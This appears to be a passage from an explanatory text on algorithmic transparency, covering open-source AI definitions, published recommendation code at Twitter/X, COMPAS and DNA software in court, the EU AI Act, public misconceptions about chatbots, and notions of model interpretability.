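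| Training code | What the training rewarded, and how the developers separated training cases from test cases | What the model learned from the data |
| Weights, with running code | The output for any input the outsider chooses | Where the weights came from, and whether the company's own service uses them |
| Training data | Who or what is missing from the data, and whether test items were in it | Which patterns the model picked up |
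| Logs | What the system did in real cases, and how often people stepped in | What it would do in other cases, and whether anyone altered the records |

Published code reveals the most about a program when people wrote its rules and users run it themselves. In July 2026, users discovered that a command-line tool for xAI's Grok model could upload the entire folder in which they ran it. One user who ran it in a home directory reported that it had uploaded passwords, documents and photographs to xAI's servers. According to Willison (2026), *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code. A programmer can read such code to see which files the tool sends, then build the program from it to be sure of running the code they read. But the code cannot show whether xAI deleted the files it had already received, as Elon Musk promised, because those were on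 the company's own computers.

### The 2024 definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It requires developers to supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. There was no agreed equivalent for a learned model, so OSI consulted people for two years and published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, called the process "a difficult journey" with an "occasional heated exchange", as BigDATAwire (2024) reported.

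Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must supply the weights and the code used to prepare the data, train the model and run it. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

People disagreed over whether describing the training data is enough for an AI system to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to share any training data they may legally pass on. If others can download or buy the data, developers must say where. If developers cannot share it, as with medical records, they must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

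Critics wanted all training data to be public. They argued that outsiders could not otherwise fully reproduce a model or check its security, as Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* explains. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replied that laws which let a developer train on data often forbid sharing it, and that "public domain" means different things in different countries. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, OSI argued that requiring full release would put open-source developers at a disadvantage against companies with closed systems.

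OSI has a good case if openness is meant to let people change a model, since they can train it further from its weights without the original data. Its critics have a better case when it comes to checking a result. In the earlier X-ray example, a careful reader could have spotted the leakage from a truthful description of how the researchers shuffled X-rays instead of patients. If the description was wrong, nobody could find out without the records. OSI accepts that its definition does not require full reproducibility.

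Volunteers who tested the definition found that five models or model families met it, including OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked required parts or had restrictive terms. Companies often call a model "open" when they have published only its weights, which does not meet the definition.

### Why source code may be neither necessary nor sufficient

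*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair. Many legal scholars had assumed that disclosure would make such decisions accountable. The argument covers decisions about loans, visas, tax audits and airport searches.

They gave several reasons why code may not be enough. Most people can't read it, and experts miss things. For years, Juniper, a network equipment maker, sold security devices whose software had a back door (a hidden way in) that expert reviewers had not noticed. With a learned model, as with the two spam filters, the code does not contain the rule that decides people's cases.

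Running the program helps, but nobody can try every input. A benefits form with 60 yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2^60 ways, more than a billion billion. At a thousand forms a second, testing them all would take over 36 million years. If reading the code shows that the program ignores 50 of the questions, 2^10 = 1,024 forms are enough to cover every case. Testing a large neural network usually can't be shortened this way, because nearly every part of the input can affect the result.

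Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Kroll and colleagues point out that programmers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed with proof in mind. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be unfair.

Even someone who understands the published rule may wonder whether an official followed it. An official running a visa lottery could rerun a fair program until a friend won, and that result would look like any other. Some learned models also change after every decision, so the published version is out of date before anyone has studied it.

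Publishing code may be unnecessary, because an agency can prove some things about a program while keeping it secret. It can show that it fixed its rule before it knew who would apply and then used the same rule for everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. Secrecy is sometimes desirable, since tax cheats who knew exactly which signs trigger an audit would avoid them.

The word "often" in their claim is important. Reading the code was a sensible way to find out what the Grok tool uploaded. Their argument is strongest for learned models, systems that involve chance, and programs that run where the public can't see them.

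### How a commitment ties a decision to a program

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that nobody can open early or alter. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work back from the string to the file or find a second file that gives the same string. A lender that uses a learned model could proceed as follows:

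1. Before taking applications, the lender puts its program and weights into one file. It adds a long random number, called the opening key, and hashes the two together.
2. It publishes the resulting string in a newspaper, which fixes the date.
3. For each application, it makes two more strings in the same way, one from the applicant's data and one from the decision, and gives both to the applicant.
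4. If a rejected applicant sues, the lender gives the court the program, the data, the decision and the opening keys. The court's expert hashes them again. If the strings match, nobody has changed anything since the lender sealed it.
5. The expert runs the program on the applicant's data and checks that it produces the same decision.

The opening key, a random number, prevents guessing. A decision can only be "yes" or "no", so without the key an applicant could hash both words and see which one matched.

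The fifth step is essential because the earlier ones show only that the lender had this program on that date. If a prejudiced clerk had rejected someone the program would have accepted, the rerun would show it. A clerk whose decision happened to match the program's would go undetected, but that applicant still received the decision the fixed rule gives.

A dishonest lender could seal two programs and later open whichever suited it, so the court must make sure that only one was in force. The rerun must reproduce the original answer exactly, so it needs software without the rounding differences described earlier. If the program makes random choices, the lender must fix them in a way that neither side can control. If a lender claims to have lost an opening key, the court could assume that the missing file would have counted against the lender.

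A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender prove mathematically that the sealed program, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision, without unsealing any of them. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else. However, making such a proof takes far more computing than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for a large model.

A lender that rejects everyone from one neighbourhood would pass all these checks if it did so consistently. Kim (2017) made this kind of objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so technical tools cannot guarantee its absence and people should keep auditing the results of automated decisions. Kroll and colleagues consider such audits weak because they treat the program as a closed box and can't show why it treated two people differently. But someone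 who wants to know whether a lender rejects one group more often needs the results, whatever the cause.

### Twitter's and X's recommendation code

Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations on 31 March 2023, five months after Musk bought the company. The system was a mixture of learned models and rules that people had written. The models estimated how likely a user was to like, retweet or reply to a tweet. The program then multiplied each probability by a number that Twitter's staff had chosen, and added up the results:

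score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

These weights are settings chosen by people, unlike the fitted weights inside the models. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as much as 75, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Suppose that a user has a 10% chance of liking a sunset photo, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 0.1% chance of replying. For an insult to the user's football team, the chances are 2%, 0.5% and 2%. Counting only these three actions, the scores are

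photo: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.097

insult: 0.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.005 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.555

The insult ranks far higher because it is likely to provoke a reply. But nobody outside Twitter could calculate the score of a real tweet, because the company withheld the models that estimated the probabilities. Arvind Narayanan explained in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that releasing the models or their training data would have violated users' privacy. He also noted that Twitter stored the weights outside the main code because it changed them often, so it had to publish them separately.

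Twitter's published code showed that the company multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, since reach also depends on how users respond. People who read the code also found labels marking whether a tweet's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said the labels were used only for internal statistics, and the company soon removed them.

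In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published code for a new system in which a model similar to its chatbot Grok ranks posts. This time it withheld the weights for likes and replies "for security reasons", as well as the trained model and any account of its training data. "We don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm," the researcher Ruggero Lazzaroni said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He also said the 2023 version had counted real likes and replies, but that version's published formula already used predictions of them. The larger change was that the new model learns directly from a user's history, which leaves few hand-written rules to read.

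Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist in Hamburg, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that any political slant would now be in the trained model, not in the code. A model trained to predict reactions may learn that angry posts get them, even if nobody wrote code to favour such posts. This is plausible, but nobody could test it with the January release.

X later published more, including notes with its May version that list 15 actions the model predicts (X, 2026). One is whether the user will "dwell" on a post. In 2023, Narayanan had been glad that Twitter seemed not to use this signal, because people linger over trashy posts that they would never share. The May release also included a miniature trained model, which let outsiders run the whole process but not see how the full-sized model would rank a post.

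In August, X published the weights it had withheld in January and the code for its filters, making the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also let people who post regularly download a file listing any labels it had applied to their accounts or posts. In September, it began notifying users when local laws had made their posts less visible (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). Someone who suspects X of hiding their posts will learn more from these labels and notices than from the code, if X reports them honestly.

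Publishing code does not show that X runs it. Musk acknowledged this problem in July, when he promised to release the entire codebase with "no exceptions" and invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matched the live system (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). *Auf GitHub* (Pensler) reports that unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, but this does not show that they compared it with what the servers run. Even a proper comparison would confirm a match only on the day of the visit. If X sealed each version of its program and model, along with a random sample of users' feeds, reviewers could later rerun those feeds to check the months between visits.

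Outsiders can also study X by collecting posts and seeing what spreads, but they need data from the company to do this. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

### A risk score and a DNA program in court

Defendants have a more pressing reason than social-media users to ask how a program works. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, referring to a score from a program called COMPAS that rated him as likely to reoffend. The company behind COMPAS treated its scoring method as a trade secret.

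Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers about himself that went into the score and that the score was not the only basis for the sentence. But it required that judges receive written warnings about COMPAS, including one that its scoring method was secret.

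COMPAS is a small learned model that adds up weighted facts, such as age and criminal record. Its makers set the weights using data on past offenders. With the formula and weights, Loomis's lawyers could have recalculated his score by hand and seen how much each fact contributed, which they could not do by checking the answers alone. Because the model is small, disclosure would have been much more useful to him than to someone judged by a large neural network.

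The formula would not have shown whether the scores were accurate or treated groups equally. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied these questions without the formula, by comparing the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with their later records. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, because a score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. The case supports Kim's view that audits are useful even when the program stays closed.

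A New Jersey appeals court ruled the opposite way on secrecy in *State v. Pickett* in February 2021. Prosecutors wanted to use a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett, accused of a fatal shooting, to a gun that carried DNA from several people. Scientists wrote TrueAllele's statistical rules, so it is not a learned model in the sense used here. The software uses those rules to work out which combinations of people could have produced a sample.

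The company, Cybergenetics, said the program had about 170,000 lines of code and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. It offered to let the defence inspect the code under strict conditions, including heavy financial liability for any leak. The court instead ordered the company to give the defence's experts access under a protective order, with confidentiality terms set by a judge.

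There is evidence that reading a program's code can uncover errors. After a federal judge ordered the release of a DNA program used by New York City's laboratory, a defence expert found a function that discarded some of the data and was missing from the published description of the method. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound. Cybergenetics could cite published tests of the accuracy of its own DNA program, TrueAllele, but tests on known samples may miss an error that affects only unusual mixtures. Because people wrote the program's rules, a reader can compare the code with the method the company says it uses.

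The two rulings do not directly conflict, because Loomis had pleaded guilty and was contesting his sentence, while Pickett was challenging evidence of guilt before his trial. But the protective order in Pickett's case is a good answer to the trade-secret argument in both, because a defence expert can examine a formula without passing it to a competitor.

### Imperial College's epidemic simulator

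In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, estimated that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow it. The estimate came from a simulator, later called CovidSim, which moves imaginary people between homes, schools and workplaces, where they can infect one another. Scientists wrote its rules and chose most of its numbers from what they knew about the disease and the population, so it is not a machine-learning model.

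Imperial published a tidied version of the code at the end of April. Professional programmers derided it, and two called it a "buggy mess" in a newspaper. They complained that it was hard to read, had too few automatic tests, and could give different results from the same starting settings. The last complaint was partly right. The simulator uses chance, so its users average many runs, but the same starting settings should still give the same results, and in some modes they did not.

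Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the published code and compared the output with the March report. Most of the figures differed by less than 5%, which refuted the suggestion that bad programming had produced the report's numbers. However, Eglen was running the team's own code, so he would have repeated any mistake in its assumptions.

CovidSim's assumptions turned out to be a bigger problem than the untidy code people had judged it by. In 2021 Edeling and colleagues varied the simulator's inputs systematically. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters mattered most, and that the simulator could magnify uncertainty about those 19 by up to 300%. It also did not match the recorded course of the epidemic well. The researchers needed the code to find these problems, because they had to run it many times with different inputs.

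### What European regulators can demand

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives regulators access that the public does not have. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, national authorities can see the technical documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have found that tests and checks of the documents are not enough. The duties on these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them, for most uses until December 2027.

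Examining data and tests before source code makes sense for learned models, because their code may be the least informative part. Under a separate provision of the Act, an outside body that has to certify a high-risk system can ask for the trained model and its parameters, again as a last resort.

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

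Companies object that officials could leak trade secrets. The Act binds officials to confidentiality and specifically mentions source code, but secrets could still be stolen from a regulator's computers. Regulators can reduce that risk by inspecting the most valuable files on the company's premises and testing the model remotely, without keeping copies.

The security objection, that openness helps people cheat, is fair for spam filters and tax audits. Narayanan replies that, in principle, the risk is not an argument against transparency for social media, because platforms can detect cheating and adjust their systems. He adds that this takes engineers, many of whom Twitter had let go. X also weakened its case in August by publishing the weights it had called too sensitive in January. Neither objection is a good reason to refuse an inspector bound to secrecy, although the public must then trust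 the inspector's report.

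## How non-specialists picture AI systems

Most people who use a chatbot will never read its code or weights, or a report by someone who has. They still have some idea of how it works, which affects what they suspect and what they ask to see. A user who thinks programmers wrote the answers, for example, will expect to find them in the code.

### What people think happens inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI and weighted the answers to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the full data, which the pollsters released. In the poll, 86% knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but far fewer could say what it does to produce an answer.

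| What people think the chatbot is doing | Share | What would follow if they were right |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | A wrong answer comes from a wrong entry, which somebody could correct |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | A fluent answer can be false |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | The code or its files contain every answer |
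| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% | Replies slow down when many people ask at once |

Mishra counts guessing the next words as the correct answer, which 28% of respondents chose. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that they didn't know. Someone choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, so the result is poor evidence that even 28% knew the answer. The 45% who chose the same wrong answer are more informative, because guessing alone would not lead so many people to it.

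Using chatbots did not seem to help. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% of all respondents said that it had read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers had written rules for it, and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users did do better than others on this question, as did graduates, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules.

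The wrong answers are reasonable descriptions of other systems. Programmers wrote the rules for most older software, ELIZA followed a script, and prosecutors say people in a call centre did the work of Nate's app. News reports may also encourage the idea that AI systems consult a database. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023), a report on a poll about AI in search engines, said language models "use massive databases of existing information". Developers train models on huge collections of text, but a finished model does not need to consult them, just as the spam filter kept three numbers and no emails.

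Only 51% of Searchlight's respondents knew that "hallucination" means that an AI system makes things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra argues that people who think AI looks up answers in a database will trust the answers too much, because they assume that someone has verified them. This is plausible, but the analysis does not compare trust in chatbots between people with different ideas of how AI works.

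CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, interviewed chatbot users in the United States and India. *Where Information Comes From* reports that they had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots produce language, so they spoke of "thinking" and "reading". People may use such words without having a theory of how chatbots work, since they also say that a phone "thinks" it is in another time zone. Even Searchlight's correct answer about training used the word "read". CNTI's interviewees were also vague about human institutions. Almost none could explain how they judged a source's credibility, except by a sense that some news outlets have a political slant.

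### Whether "predicts the next word" is a good answer

Searchlight's preferred answer correctly describes how a language model produces text, one token at a time, but it leaves out much of how a current chatbot works.

"Guessing" describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, better than it describes the finished product. After that stage, developers usually use reinforcement learning to favour answers that score well. The model's probabilities then no longer simply estimate how an ordinary text would continue.

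Many chatbots can also search the web or run programs. A chatbot that searches does look something up, then generates an answer using what it found. People who chose the database are partly right about these answers, although the model can still misreport a page it has just retrieved.

The phrase "predicts the next word" also describes a model's output but not the calculation behind it. If a model correctly continues "4,817 × 362 =" with 1,743,754, readers can't tell from the phrase whether it multiplied the numbers, remembered the answer or got lucky. The AI agents that can rerun scientific papers' code also produce one token at a time, but readers might expect very little of chatbots when they are described as "glorified autocomplete systems", as they have been by Gizmodo, a technology website.

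The phrase "predicts the next word" is useful for warning laypeople that a fluent sentence may be false, but it is a poor guide to which tasks a system can do. A fuller description is that a chatbot builds its reply piece by piece, using patterns from its training and sometimes material it has just looked up.

### When magic makes people keener

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in most of their tests that people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it. They usually measured what people objectively knew with a multiple-choice test. When they asked 301 people online to predict the result, 64% expected those who knew more to want to use AI more. All 36 executives they asked at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

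| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement in an international poll with four statements, such as that AI products make life easier | Countries with more AI expertise had less receptive publics |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | How much they would let a chatbot do of four written assignments | Ten more correct answers out of 25 went with about half a point less on a five-point scale |
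| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | Higher scorers reported less use, even after allowing for general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI or a human on five tasks, such as inventing a recipe | Lower scorers leaned more towards AI and found it more magical |
| 5 | 1,000 people online | The four statements from Study 1 | Lower scorers were slightly more receptive and felt more awe |
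| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI or a human on 26 tasks | The link was weaker for tasks that people thought needed fewer distinctly human qualities |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI or a human on ten tasks | The link reversed for tasks that did not seem to need human qualities |

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a perception of AI as magical. People who think that judging a joke takes a sense of humour may be amazed that a program can do it, and their awe makes them want to use it. Knowing that the program matches patterns makes it less impressive. In Study 7, the researchers randomly gave some people tasks such as writing an opinionated editorial, and others tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources. Each extra correct answer on a 17-question test went with a fall of 0.12 in preference for AI on a seven-point scale for tasks like the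 editorial, and a rise of 0.08 for tasks like checking sources.

The less knowledgeable participants were more afraid of AI's effect on humanity, thought it less ethical and, in Study 5, rated it as less capable. Despite these doubts, they were more willing to use AI, and this willingness was associated with seeing it as magical. Seeing AI as magical therefore doesn't simply lead to trust or distrust.

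The studies do not establish that ignorance causes enthusiasm, because the researchers measured what people knew but did not change it. Study 7 assigned tasks at random, so it is good evidence that the kind of task affects the link between knowledge and enthusiasm, but people still differed in many ways besides their test scores. The comparison of countries is even weaker evidence, because its measure of literacy included AI job titles and online programming activity, which are poor indicators of what an ordinary citizen knows.

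Tully and colleagues used mediation analysis to test the role of magic. They estimated how people's sense of magic changed with each extra correct answer, and how receptivity changed with the sense of magic among people with the same score, then multiplied the two. In Study 4, each extra correct answer was associated with a fall of 0.10 in preference for AI, of which the path through magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03, or roughly 10% to 30%. This calculation assumes that a sense of magic makes people more receptive to AI. But people who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical, which would produce the same numbers.

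Careless answers could also create some of the link. The average participant in Study 3 scored about 1.8 on a 1-to-5 scale of AI use. Someone clicking at random would average 3 and do badly on the test, and so would look like a heavy user who knows little about AI. The researchers used attention checks, which catch many such people but perhaps not all of them.

The tests are imperfect. In the 17-question version, the researchers counted "programmed by computer code" as the right description of AI systems and "programmed using data" as wrong, although data determine most of what a learned model does. One doubtful question would not overturn the results, but it shows that even researchers testing AI literacy can treat learned models like older software.

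### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are often wrong about how well they understand something. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
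2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People's ratings of how well they understood a mechanism fell after they tried to explain it. Someone may feel sure they understand how a zip works until they try to write down what holds the teeth together. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

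One likely cause is that people confuse being able to use a device with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker, and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. This may also be why regular chatbot users did no better than others on Searchlight's question, since people can learn to get good answers without learning how the model produces them.

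People can rate their understanding lower without having found a gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, by Meyers, Budge and colleagues, reports that people who had tried to explain a zip also said they knew less about how snow forms. Part of the fall in ratings may therefore be a general loss of confidence. People can also raise their standards as they learn. In *Better Together?* (2024), most novices who read explanations of an AI system told the researchers that their understanding had improved, but rated it the same as before because they had discovered how much there was to know.

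*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) compared people's understanding of algorithms with their understanding of human experts. In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants rated how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm made a decision. Some did so straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they could not. The table gives the average ratings out of seven.

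| Decision | Human, without explaining first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, without explaining first | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant's video interview is | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows a joint disease | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People thought they understood human judges, recruiters and radiologists much better than algorithms, but most of that difference disappeared once they had to explain how each made decisions. They overestimated their understanding of both, but more so for humans.

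Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that another person does the same. To test this, they told some participants it is easy for ordinary people to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others it is very hard. Those who heard it was easy rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for the others. The two groups rated their understanding of an algorithm almost equally, at 3.96 and 3.99. A chatbot that talks like a person, as ELIZA did, might invite more of this projection than a scoring program does, but these experiments did not test conversation.

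The same researchers ask whether society holds algorithms to an unfairly high standard of transparency. Their results suggest that feeling one understands a judge is a poor reason to prefer the judge, but they do not show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque, because the participants were laypeople who knew nothing specific about either. The algorithm in the first experiment was COMPAS, whose formula was small enough to read if the company had released it.

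Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge argue in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that the illusion may also make patients reluctant to use medical AI. In figures Cadario (2020) presented from the same research, people rated their understanding of a human provider's decisions at 5.31 out of seven and of an algorithm's at 4.20. A brief explanation raised these ratings to 5.79 and 5.71. Willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.61 to 5.31, nearly identical to the figure for the human provider.

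Here researchers did change what people thought they knew, and explaining the algorithm made people more willing to use it. Tully and colleagues had warned that demystifying AI might reduce its appeal. Both could be right if people see diagnosis as more analytical than emotional, because the link Tully and colleagues found between knowledge of AI and its appeal reversed for such tasks. But the explanation did not make the algorithm more accurate, so the extra willingness was not necessarily warranted.

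Explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed non-technical users a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay. It combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the borrower. A coloured table showed how much each fact contributed to each prediction. For instance, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven percentage points.

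In the online version of the study, 107 people rated their understanding at 4.33 out of seven after seeing only the model's predictions, and at 4.75 after seeing the explanations. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got 2.66 right on average, compared with about 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their rating fell to 3.64. The explanations had made people more confident than their understanding justified. However, everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

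Getting an explanation from a chatbot may make the illusion of understanding worse. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, some of the 102 students read explanations from a version of ChatGPT and others read the same texts directly. The chatbot group overestimated themselves most when predicting how well they could explain the topics, and wrote less accurate explanations than those who read the texts. The sample was small, and the students were not explaining how AI works.

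### What people need an explanation for

Many people are not looking for an explanation of how an AI system works. CNTI (2026) found that few of its interviewees sought information for its own sake, and that most wanted help deciding or doing something. The interviewees were describing their everyday use of chatbots, but someone denied a loan on the basis of a model's output is also likely to want information they can act on.

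Suppose that a lender uses a model like the one in Chromik and colleagues' study. The average risk of default is 32%. For one applicant, the explanation adds 25 percentage points for a missed payment and 6 for having no degree, and subtracts 7 for having three children. The predicted risk is

32 + 25 + 6 − 7 = 56%

and the lender refuses anyone above 40%. The applicant might then ask four questions.

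The list of contributions shows fairly well why the lender refused the applicant, because the missed payment raised the risk far more than anything else.

To find out whether the decision would change without the missed payment, the lender has to run the model again with that fact changed. Subtracting the 25 points for the missed payment gives 31%, which would be low enough, but the model might give a different figure because the effect of one fact can depend on the others. Chromik and colleagues' table came with a tool for rerunning the model this way.

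The calculation can't show who is responsible for the decision. People at the lender chose to use the model and set the limit at 40%, and its developers chose the data. An applicant who objects to the limit needs to know who set it, and a better explanation of the 100 trees would not help with that objection.

To contest the decision, the applicant needs to see the facts the lender used, in case the missed payment was someone else's, and to reach a person who can reverse the decision. Loomis could check the facts about himself but not the calculation.

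An explanation can please people without answering any of these questions. Tully and colleagues cite research by Tomaino and others in which customers an algorithm had refused were less dissatisfied if they learned its overall goal. A lender could tell every applicant that its model aims to "keep lending affordable for everyone", which might soothe them but would not help them find an error.

Chatbot users can ask the model why it gave an answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the reply is not really an explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. The reply can still be useful when it contains something the user can check, such as a rule or a calculation. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the model treated them unfairly, because the model can give a reasonable-sounding justification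 for a biased decision.

### Distrust of the companies

Someone can have an accurate picture of a chatbot and still distrust the company that runs it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% used chatbots, but 59% distrusted companies and 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI. Two in five thought AI would make society worse. These opinions are about institutions and consequences, and people could hold any of them whether they thought chatbots relied on a database, a script or learned patterns.

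Other polls find similar pessimism. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 42% of Americans expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative, 18% positive, and 32% equally positive and negative. Pew Research Center notes that people associate "AI" with anything from chatbots to smartwatches and science fiction, so two respondents who give the same answer may have different things in mind.

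Young adults use chatbots most and are among the most doubtful about AI. In Pew's survey, as reported by Search Engine Journal, 66% of people under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, and 48% of the under-30s expected AI's effect to be negative. In the Searchlight survey, the youngest adults were also the most likely to know that chatbots learn from huge amounts of text. Neither using AI nor knowing something about it seems to have removed their doubts. In Tully and colleagues' third study, by contrast, people who knew more used AI less, but age groups differ in many ways besides knowledge.

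Researchers can easily confuse the two kinds of distrust. Tully and colleagues measured receptivity with four statements, including "I trust companies using artificial intelligence as much as I trust other companies". Someone who disagrees with that statement may have no complaint about the technology. The Searchlight survey covered attitudes as well as mechanisms, so researchers could use its public data to check whether people with different pictures of a chatbot also feel differently about AI.

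Teaching people how language models work could correct the belief that a chatbot looks answers up, but it would do little to ease worries about what a company does with their information, such as the files that xAI's tool uploaded.

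## What specialists count as understanding a model

Specialists disagree on what counts as understanding a learned model. Some require the ability to work through its calculation by hand. Others require knowing what each part does, or being able to predict how the model will behave when they change it. Someone's grasp of a model can meet one of these standards but not the others, so two experts who know the same facts about it may disagree on whether anyone understands it.

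### Following the model, its parts or its training

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the weights and work out the output by hand, doing every calculation, in a reasonable time. The office worker's spam filter qualifies, since a reader can score a message in a few seconds. Lipton points out that a model's size matters as well as its type. A weighted sum is a simple kind of model, but one with 100,000 inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network. A decision tree that takes each case through 20 yes-or-no questions is quick to use, but it can have more than a million endings, which is too many for a person to take in.

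Decomposability means that every input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning, as w1 = 3 does in the spam filter. Lipton warns that these meanings can be fragile. A model that predicts who will catch flu may give vaccination a positive weight because many vaccinated people are old and frail. If its makers add age to the inputs, the weight may turn negative. Someone who reads the positive weight without thinking about the missing inputs will wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

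Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that some procedures work. For example, the spam filter's procedure is certain to find a setting of its three weights that sorts all the training messages correctly, if one exists. Large neural networks have no comparable guarantee, which was Rahimi's complaint in the alchemy dispute.

Lipton adds that humans have none of these kinds of transparency. People explain their decisions afterwards, without revealing what happened in their brains. He calls these explanations post-hoc and thinks they can still be informative.

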